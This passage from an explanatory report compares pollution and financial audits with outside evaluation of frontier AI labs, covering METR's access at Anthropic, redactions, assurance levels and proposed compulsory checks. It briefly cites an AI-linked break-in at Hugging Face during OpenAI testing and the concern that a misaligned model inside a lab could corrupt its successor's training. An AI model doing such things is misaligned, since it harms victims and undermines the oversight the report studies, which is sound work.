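About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution again. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the four economists' own research centre, puts the reduction at 28%. But the share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and a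 few extremely high readings in the comparison group account for part of it. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

The dirtiest plants responded most to more honest audits because the regulator was most likely to act against them. When its inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's power over 70% of the time. It did so less than 10% of the time for plants less than 50% over the limit.

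The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when bonuses for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but the researchers did not randomize them separately. The experiment also lasted only two years, and auditors might start bribing the engineers who check them if the system ran longer. By a tentative estimate, the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of about $7,300.

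### Using the reports

Gujarat's manufacturers complained that the regulator never did anything with the audits, and they asked a court to abolish the requirement. In 2010 the Gujarat High Court refused and ordered the regulator not to let the data "collect dust in the archives of the office", according to Harvard Kennedy School (2016). In 2015 the regulator began assigning auditors at random across the state, using software that gave officials no say in who audited whom.

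India has since adopted random assignment nationally. The Environment Audit Rules, issued by the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025), also let auditors working for the government enter sites, take samples and obtain documents. However, the rules leave audit fees to later guidelines, and if an auditor and an official disagree, the official's report prevails.

*The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a critique by two law students published by Law and Other Things, objects that officials' power to overrule auditors could make an audit meaningless and that nobody has to publish the reports. That power is defensible, because auditors make mistakes and some take bribes. But officials can also be wrong or corrupt, and if both the auditor's and the officials' reports stay secret, people living near a plant cannot tell whom to believe.

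### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Enron, a Texas energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after using partnerships run by its own executives to hide debts and losses. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world. Andersen earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for non-audit work. It had also charged Enron $5.7 million for advice on some of the partnerships.

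Andersen's partners knew Enron was a risky client. According to Fox News (2015), they met in February 2001 and decided to keep it, estimating that its fees could reach $100 million a year. The lead auditor, David Duncan, was urged in a memo to look further into whether the SEC would accept Enron's partnerships, but he told congressional investigators that nobody had done so. When an accounting specialist at Andersen objected to Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the account.

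Enron's executives hid some documents from the auditors, but Andersen had seen enough to be worried. The main problem was that Enron chose and paid its auditor. When Enron's board published an inquiry in February 2002, Andersen dismissed it as "nothing more than a self-review" (quoted in Accountancy Age, *Andersen Statement, 2 February 2002*, 2002). The objection was reasonable, but it also applied to Andersen, which had judged partnerships it had advised on.

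Andersen had far more to lose than Enron could pay it. Its fees from Enron in 2000 equaled about 0.6% of its 2001 worldwide revenue of about $9.3 billion. Under the bond model, a firm with so much at stake should have been careful, but Duncan's career depended heavily on one client, even though the reputation at stake was the whole firm's.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which set up a body to oversee auditors and restricted the other services they could sell to clients. The act also required a committee of independent directors to hire the auditor. Duflo and colleagues note that three former SEC chairmen wanted to make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt that rule. Gujarat's three-year limit suggests that rotation alone might have achieved little, since a company that picks each new auditor can keep picking lenient ones.

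### EY and Wirecard

In June 2020 the German payments company Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion, about a quarter of its balance sheet, probably did not exist. Wirecard had claimed that trustees held the money in Asian bank accounts. EY had audited its accounts for around a decade. According to the *Financial Times*, EY had for several years accepted documents and screenshots from a trustee and from Wirecard, without asking the Singapore bank that supposedly held much of the cash. Auditors routinely ask banks directly, and doing so would have served the same purpose as the call to the clearing house that the SEC never made about Madoff.

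Being paid by Wirecard does not fully explain EY's failure, because Wirecard also paid KPMG, which helped expose the fraud. Wirecard hired KPMG in October 2019 to investigate fraud allegations the newspaper had published. KPMG refused to accept the trustee's paperwork as proof and reported in April 2020 that it could not confirm about €1 billion of the cash. EY then insisted on better evidence, and two banks in the Philippines told it that documents bearing their names were false.

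EY said the fraud was elaborate and that even a thorough audit may not detect a conspiracy to deceive the auditor. That is true of many frauds, but forged bank documents mainly deceive auditors who get them from someone other than the bank. The missing condition was access to evidence at its source, which EY could have insisted on sooner.

Germany's financial regulator made matters worse by banning investors from taking new bets against Wirecard's shares for two months in early 2019, and later filing a criminal complaint against two of the journalists. The body that supervises German auditors did not penalize EY until 2023, when it fined the firm €500,000 and banned it from taking on new audits of major companies for two years.

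### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, and flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new airliners in the United States, but it lets the manufacturer's employees do much of the checking on its behalf. Boeing chose and paid these employees.

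In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS switched on unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. House committee investigators later found that at least four Boeing employees working on the FAA's behalf knew about the test and had not told the agency. When Boeing surveyed employees in that role in 2016, 39% of those who replied perceived possible undue pressure. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development. In 2021 it admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA staff who decided what pilots needed to learn about the system.

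Payment and access were both at fault, but the most serious weakness was that knowledge of the danger did not lead to action. Boeing's employees had evidence of the danger but little power to stop the programme, and the FAA, which could have stopped it, lacked much of that evidence. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem, but the agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came about three months after the analysis.

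Defenders of delegation point out that the FAA could never hire enough engineers to check every part, and that flying became extremely safe during decades when manufacturers' staff did some of the checking. Congress accepted part of this argument in 2020, when it kept the system but required the FAA to approve the individual employees who do this work and made it illegal for manufacturers to interfere with them.

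### Philosophical objections to audit

More checking may not remedy these failures. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in a series of BBC lectures that the wrong kind of checking makes people less trustworthy. *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (O'Neill, 2002) was mainly about British public services, which the government judged by targets and league tables. A school could improve its ranking by choosing easier exams, and a hospital could shorten its waiting list by putting quick operations ahead of urgent ones. Staff also had less time for pupils and patients because they spent time on records that protected them from complaints.

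She thought openness could also backfire, because people who know that everything they write will become public may "massage the truth". In her view, lies damage trust more than secrecy does.

O'Neill cites growing reports of mistrust as a sign that the reforms were failing. This is her weakest evidence, because she also argues that people's answers to pollsters reveal little about whom they actually trust. She could reply that she was judging the reformers by their own standard, since they had promised to restore trust. Her examples of distorted incentives are stronger. Gujarat's old system had a similar problem, because auditors learned to produce figures that would satisfy the regulator.

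O'Neill accepts that people need to check one another's claims. She calls for "intelligent accountability", in which professionals explain their work to independent judges who have the time and experience to assess it. The aim is to trust people who deserve it and not those who don't. That requires tracing claims to their sources and testing them. She also insists that checking has to end somewhere, because every guarantee depends on someone nobody has fully checked.

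In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power examined the spread of auditing since the early 1980s from company accounts to medicine, teaching, technology and the environment. He argued that auditors often inspect an organisation's paperwork and control systems because these are easier to examine than the work itself. An audit can then become a ritual that reassures the public without revealing much. When an audit fails, governments tend to order more audits instead of asking whether the first one could have worked.

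Power would keep some checks, but he wants people to ask when an audit is worth having and when to leave more to professional judgment. Critics wanted a clearer account of the mechanism that sustains the effects he describes. *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) offers one based on how audit trails develop inside organisations.

Gujarat's old audits fit Power's description well, since plants paid for reports that the regulator barely used and auditors had partly made up. The experiment is also evidence that better rules can turn a ritual into a useful check. It largely avoided the problem with targets that O'Neill described, because auditors had to match an independent measurement to earn the bonus and could not get it just by making the plant look clean.

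### Six conditions for a useful audit

The experiment and the failures suggest six conditions.

| Condition | What it requires | A case where it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Someone other than the company chooses the auditor and sets the pay | Andersen kept Enron as a client despite its doubts |
| Access | The auditor gets evidence from its source | EY accepted papers about Wirecard's cash from a trustee |
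| A stated standard | The auditor knows in advance what counts as failure | OceanGate relied on its own judgment of the Titan's hull |
| Checks on the checker | Someone else repeats a sample of the work | Gujarat's auditors reported false readings for years |
| The right to publish | The auditor can release findings without the company's permission | The public saw only a summary of WilmerHale's findings on Altman |
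| Power to act | Someone can stop the activity or punish a violation, and is willing to | The FAA let the 737 MAX fly after the first crash |

The evidence for these conditions is uneven. The experiment tested independence and checks on the auditors' work together. The evidence for the other four conditions comes mostly from individual failures, which could have had other causes.

Strength at one step of an audit cannot make up for a serious weakness at another. Suppose an auditor has an 80% chance of noticing a dangerous fault, an 80% chance of reporting it honestly if she does, and an 80% chance that someone acts on her report. The chance that the audit leads to action is then 51%. If the company picks and pays her, and this cuts the chance of an honest report to 20%, the overall chance falls to 13%. Giving her perfect access, so that she notices every dangerous fault, would raise it only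 to 16%.

The conditions can also conflict, because a company will resist giving full access to someone who can publish everything she sees. A workable compromise is to let the auditor publish her conclusions, what she examined, and what the company refused to show her, but require her to keep trade secrets and dangerous technical details private.

Random assignment worked in Gujarat, where dozens of firms could do the audits, but it would be risky in a field with only a few competent specialists. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when an auditor needs time to understand a complicated client.

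### Auditors have reputations too

People who rely on an audit trust the auditor instead of the company. They sometimes benefit from the auditor's wish to be trusted. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared 17 audit firms working under Gujarat's usual system. Fifteen of them reported less pollution, on average, than engineers found, but some were much more accurate than others. A firm at the 75th percentile for accuracy earned about 12% more per audit than one at the 25th, although with only 17 firms this could easily be chance.

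Some plants paid extra for an honest auditor. Duflo and colleagues think these were cleaner plants that wanted to convince the regulator they had little to hide. If they are right, concern for their reputation can keep some auditors honest even in a corrupt market. But most plants wanted leniency, so reputation alone did not end the corruption.

Andersen's collapse shows how badly a firm can suffer when it loses its reputation. A jury convicted the firm in 2002 of obstructing justice after its staff destroyed documents about Enron, and it gave up its licences to audit. According to the Levin Center's *Congress and the Enron Scandal*, 28,000 people lost their jobs. Most of them had nothing to do with Enron. The Supreme Court later overturned the conviction, but too late to save the business, as The Washington Times' *Arthur Andersen* recounts. Because the collapse left only four very large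 accounting firms, regulators now have a strong reason not to destroy another, and each of the four has less to fear.

An auditor's reputation is still easier to test than a founder's promises about future models, because other people can repeat some of the auditor's measurements, as the engineers did in Gujarat.

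## What outsiders can check at AI labs today

Frontier labs also have outside examiners, but only a few. METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, has worked on pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Since October 2026 some of its staff have worked inside Anthropic. How much METR or anyone else can confirm depends on the kind of claim a lab makes.

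### Five kinds of safety claim

Test results are the easiest claims to check once a model is released, because anyone can try their own questions on it. Outsiders see much less before release. When METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, it had ten business days with the model and could read the model's written reasoning, but it ran only a few tests of its own. Most of its evidence came from Anthropic, which supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview one employee. Anthropic could also edit METR's summary, although METR approved the final text.

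An assessment like this might expose an implausible claim, but it would probably miss bad results the lab left out. Amodei has admitted that Anthropic's reports have this weakness, even though they run to hundreds of pages. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes him as writing: "We are still the ones choosing what to include and omit."

Tests on a finished model also come too late for some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a misaligned model could do harm inside a lab long before its public release, for example by corrupting the training of its successor. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it is an evaluator that hopes to work inside labs. But the Hugging Face break-in supports the argument, because it happened during development, before any final test.

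If a lab cooperates, outsiders can study models that only its staff use. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. SpaceX did not participate.

Victims can sometimes provide independent evidence of an incident. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face detected and contained the break-in days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, and had already told the police, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it secret. But if a model misbehaves without affecting anyone outside the lab, the staff may be the only witnesses.

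Security is harder to demonstrate in public, since a detailed account of a lab's defences would help a thief. Accredited firms certify companies' general information security against published standards, but a certified lab could still lose a model to a hostile government. A better test is to hire a skilled team to attempt the theft. Labs usually keep the results confidential, so outsiders have to trust the labs' own descriptions of them.

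| Claim | What would verify it | Who has access in late 2026 | What depends on the lab's word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | Repeating the tests and seeing the records of every run | The public after release; METR and government institutes sometimes before | That the lab left nothing out |
| Security | A realistic attempt to steal the model | Certifiers and hired testers, mostly in confidence | That a capable attacker would fail |
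| Internal use | Logs of what staff and AI agents did with the model | METR at Anthropic, and at other labs during the pilot | What happens between assessments |
| Incidents | The lab's logs and the victim's evidence | Victims, regulators who receive reports, and METR in OpenAI's case | Incidents with no outside victim |
| Delays | Training records and the original schedule | Evaluators inside the lab, if it shows them | What the lab would otherwise have done |

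### Grades from public evidence

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger controls on AI, grades labs without inspecting them. For the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, it collected evidence on 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment and governance. The evidence came mainly from public documents and a voluntary survey of the companies. Eight independent experts then graded eight companies.

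The experts gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Meta and the Chinese companies Z.ai and DeepSeek got a D, and Alibaba Cloud got a D-. No company got better than a D for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that is smarter than people.

These grades, like the scores for the White House commitments, mostly reflect what companies disclose, because the experts could not see internal records. The grades also predate the incidents and policy changes of 2026.

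### How deep an audit can go

People often use "audited" for anything from a week of testing to a full inspection. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels to make the differences clear.

At Level 1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time, using some non-public information. They can judge whether the lab's claims are plausible, but they still depend heavily on what the lab gives them. At Level 2, they see more of the lab's internal records and decision-making, so they can check more of its claims directly and judge how the whole organisation handles risk. Levels 3 and 4 are for cases where the lab might be deceiving the auditor. Level 4 is meant to be strong enough for rival countries to rely on in a treaty.

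Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Auditors do not yet have the methods to reach the top levels reliably. Level 1 is close to the best that labs accepted when the proposal appeared, and METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1 fits Level 1 well. METR's longer assessment at Anthropic in autumn 2026 came closer to Level 2 because it covered internal data and interviews over several weeks, but it still fell well short of ruling out deliberate deception.

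Some of the co-authors work for organisations that could gain from a larger market for audits, including METR, Apollo, a product-testing company and an AI insurer. This is a reason to seek other advice on how much auditing the law should require. But the levels are useful to anyone who wants to know how thoroughly a lab has been audited.

### The evaluators inside Anthropic

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei promised evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to check Anthropic's safety practices and report incidents. They would study how Anthropic trains its models as well as the finished products. Ough reports that the offer included desks and access badges. Evaluators could also publish their main findings, including what access they did not receive, without Anthropic editing them.

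Anthropic began to carry out the promise within five weeks. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had started work with this kind of access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and Accenture, a consulting firm, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic gave the six METR employees workspace and company equipment.

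*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, though it can still require METR to remove some sensitive information. This is an improvement on earlier terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a short review published on 20 October but arranged before the new terms, discloses that Anthropic could have blocked the whole review. Anthropic chose not to redact anything.

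There is much less public evidence that other labs have followed. *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Altman and Musk supported the plan within hours and that the head of Google DeepMind did so the same day. In October, OpenAI agreed with three researchers it had dismissed that it should keep its promise to admit evaluators, which suggests that it had not yet fully kept that promise. The September accord requires OpenAI, Google and SpaceX to hire external auditors by the end of the year, but an auditor who visits occasionally would see far less than one with a desk and an access badge at the lab.

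### What METR found and what Anthropic removed

METR's most detailed findings about Anthropic come from an assessment that ran from 12 August, a month before Amodei's pledge, to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that about two and a half full-time people held around 15 interviews to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If AI systems are helping to build their successors, dangerous abilities could arrive sooner than outsiders expect.

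METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Its analysis of benchmark scores gave 1.9 times, but other reasonable methods gave 1.1 to 2.9.

METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately, which nobody without access could do. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic said in its public August report that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement gave a more reassuring impression than the private one,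 though it was not false.

Readers cannot check most of METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and point out where redactions mattered. Brinsa reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said the redacted details could help other labs go faster.

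McCandlish's reason for withholding the details is good, because publishing a recipe for faster AI research could make everyone less safe. Withholding them also helps Anthropic commercially, since its rivals would benefit from the same details. A second evaluator could read the withheld evidence in confidence and publish whether it agreed with METR. Anthropic's secrets would stay private, and outsiders would no longer have to rely on one organisation's judgment.

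### Is METR independent enough?

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that METR can supervise Anthropic at all, arguing that it has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges thinks that METR as an organisation would probably have to withdraw if it followed accountants' conflict-of-interest rules.

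Money is a smaller problem. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the autumn assessment, but accepted free use of its models. In August, METR announced that it had secured about $71 million in commitments over six months, so it does not need Anthropic's business to survive. But Olson notes that many safety organisations employ former lab staff and take money from funders who worry about existential risk. Such funding may give an evaluator a reason to exaggerate danger, and friendships at Anthropic may give it a reason to understate the danger.

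METR's record suggests it is willing to criticise Anthropic. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low, and expected the company to revise it. Social ties can still affect a review in subtler ways, such as by leading a reviewer to accept an explanation from a friend that she would question from a stranger.

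| Condition for a useful audit | Does METR's work at Anthropic meet it? |
|---|---|
| Independence | Partly: METR takes no fee, but Anthropic chose it |
| Access | Mostly: METR sees a lot, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests in the autumn assessment |
| A stated standard | Barely: nobody has agreed what would count as failure |
| Checks on the checker | Weakly: outsiders cannot see much of the evidence |
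| The right to publish | Mostly: METR controls its conclusions, and Anthropic can redact evidence |
| Power to act | No: METR can criticise a decision but cannot stop it |

Amodei compared evaluators inside labs with the supervisors whom governments place inside large banks. The two have similar access, but bank supervisors have more power. A bank cannot remove them, and they can order it to make changes. METR can do little more than publish its findings, so its influence depends on whether directors, customers or officials act on them.

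The missing standard may be the hardest problem to fix. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that labs' claims about losing control of AI are "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify. Cotra works at METR, an evaluator, so she is admitting the limits of her own field. She wants evaluators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, instead of certifying that a lab is safe. Other scientists could then judge both the lab and the evaluator. The redactions at Anthropic show how difficult it will be to publish that evidence.

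### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to promise that if a model reached certain levels of dangerous capability, the company would not train it further or release it until matching safeguards were ready. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with one that separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The new version dropped the promise to stop regardless of what competitors did, and allows for a delay mainly if Anthropic believes both that it is ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

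Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, less careful companies would set the pace. That may be true, but it was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. People who had trusted the company because it would stop alone lost that assurance when stopping had become more likely to matter.

Few people could object to the change. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, both co-founders, propose policy changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no veto. California's law required Anthropic to publish the change and its reasons but did not let the state reject it. Employees could complain or resign, but customers and evaluators who had relied on the old promise had no say.

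The new policy did give outsiders more to examine. Anthropic promised regular risk reports, with outside review in some cases, and METR's criticisms in May and November responded to those reports. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

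That finding came out on 5 November, almost four months after the date it described. If Anthropic's models were improving at twice the old rate, they progressed about as much in that time as they used to in seven or eight months. Reviews would be more useful as warnings if METR could publish its view before the lab trained or released the next model.

### The training delay of November 2026

Anthropic showed in November that it could still choose to slow down. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported Amodei's announcement on the 30th that the company had put off the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller experiments continued. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei presented such steps as a voluntary start on rules that he wanted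 governments to impose.

METR's staff could confirm whether the run starts in January if Anthropic shows them the records. The public will see only the date the finished model goes on sale. Evaluators would find it much harder to establish that the run would otherwise have started in November. If new chips had arrived late, for instance, Anthropic would have started late anyway and could have described the wait as a safety measure. Evaluators would need to see the schedule from before the decision and messages from the people who made it.

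Anthropic's shareholders could sue over an outright lie. But the delay may have cost them very little, so it is weak evidence of how the company would behave if safety were expensive. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading after the announcement. They could have risen for other reasons, but investors did not treat the delay as a disaster.

The six-week delay probably did little to postpone danger either. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated it would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The effect can be this small if researchers keep making progress while they wait and the later training run benefits from their improvements. The estimate comes from a model of AI progress with many uncertain assumptions, and Lifland's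 group is not neutral about whether six weeks is enough, because it wants a much longer pause. Still, the estimate would have to be too low by a factor of about 15 for the delay to put off dangerous capabilities by the full six weeks.

Amodei announced a separate 14-day wait before Anthropic uses each new frontier model for research on improving later ones. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. This wait probably has a larger effect than the training delay because it applies to every new model, whereas the training delay happens once. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate.

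An evaluator can fairly easily check any wait between the end of a model's training and its first use by Anthropic's researchers, because the company's records should show both dates. During its autumn assessment, METR found it particularly useful to know when a model became available to most employees.

Other labs' delays have been just as hard to confirm. Altman said the Hugging Face incident forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of one-off decisions.

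*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a way to verify a slowdown. Labs would regularly publish how they divide their computing power, and an independent auditor would check the figures. In the paper's example, a lab reduces the share it uses to make models more capable from 64% to 19%, and uses more for serving customers and safety research. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping that share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration in AI progress by about a year.

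Labs could mislabel research on new capabilities as safety work, since the same experiment can serve both purposes. An auditor would need to examine a sample of the projects as well as the totals. Cloud companies could confirm how much computing power a lab rented, but not what it was for.

### Proposals for compulsory checks

Amodei has called for many of these checks to become law. His June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposed compulsory testing like that which governments require for aircraft. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted officials to have the legal power to stop dangerous releases. According to The Decoder, a framework that Anthropic published would require the largest developers to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them and to publish a risk report at least every six months.

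Anthropic also proposed a system for rating and assigning evaluators, so that labs could not choose a lenient one. This resembles the reform that made pollution audits more honest in Gujarat. Aviation is a less encouraging example if following it means letting companies' own employees do much of the checking, as Boeing's did on the 737 MAX. In November Amodei also suggested requiring labs to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, compared with Anthropic's own 14 days.

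Cost is a weak objection for the largest labs. METR's autumn assessment took about half a person-year. Even at $1 million a year for each specialist, that is roughly $500,000, a tiny sum for a company that has just raised $81.3 billion. A lab would lose much more by waiting for test results, because a rival could release a similar model first. If the rule applied to every frontier lab, each would lose less ground to the others, though foreign competitors might still gain.

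Secrecy is a more serious concern, since an evaluator who works at several labs would be an attractive target for spies. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information. Evaluators can reduce the risk by working on a lab's own equipment, as METR's team does at Anthropic, and by keeping the most sensitive files there.

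A legal requirement based on immature tests could be misleading. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that labs agree on limits using measures such as perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) supports the idea as one part of a larger plan but points out that labs could game it. For example, a developer could train a very capable model never to use the letter Z, which would raise its perplexity without making it much less capable.

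A law could require labs to keep complete records, admit evaluators and publish the evidence behind their safety claims, without requiring models to pass today's tests. Regulators could add firm limits as the science improves. But a lab could comply fully and still release a dangerous model. Legislators who take that risk seriously might therefore want an emergency power to block a release before good tests exist, with a quick appeal to a court in case officials misuse it.

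Strict rules might also protect the companies that are already ahead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Amodei proposed slowing the race while Anthropic was winning it, and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. His argument is stronger against letting labs write and enforce the rules than against having rules. A government that chose the evaluators could fund them with a levy that rises with a company's use of computing power, so that Anthropic and its largest rivals would pay most of the cost.
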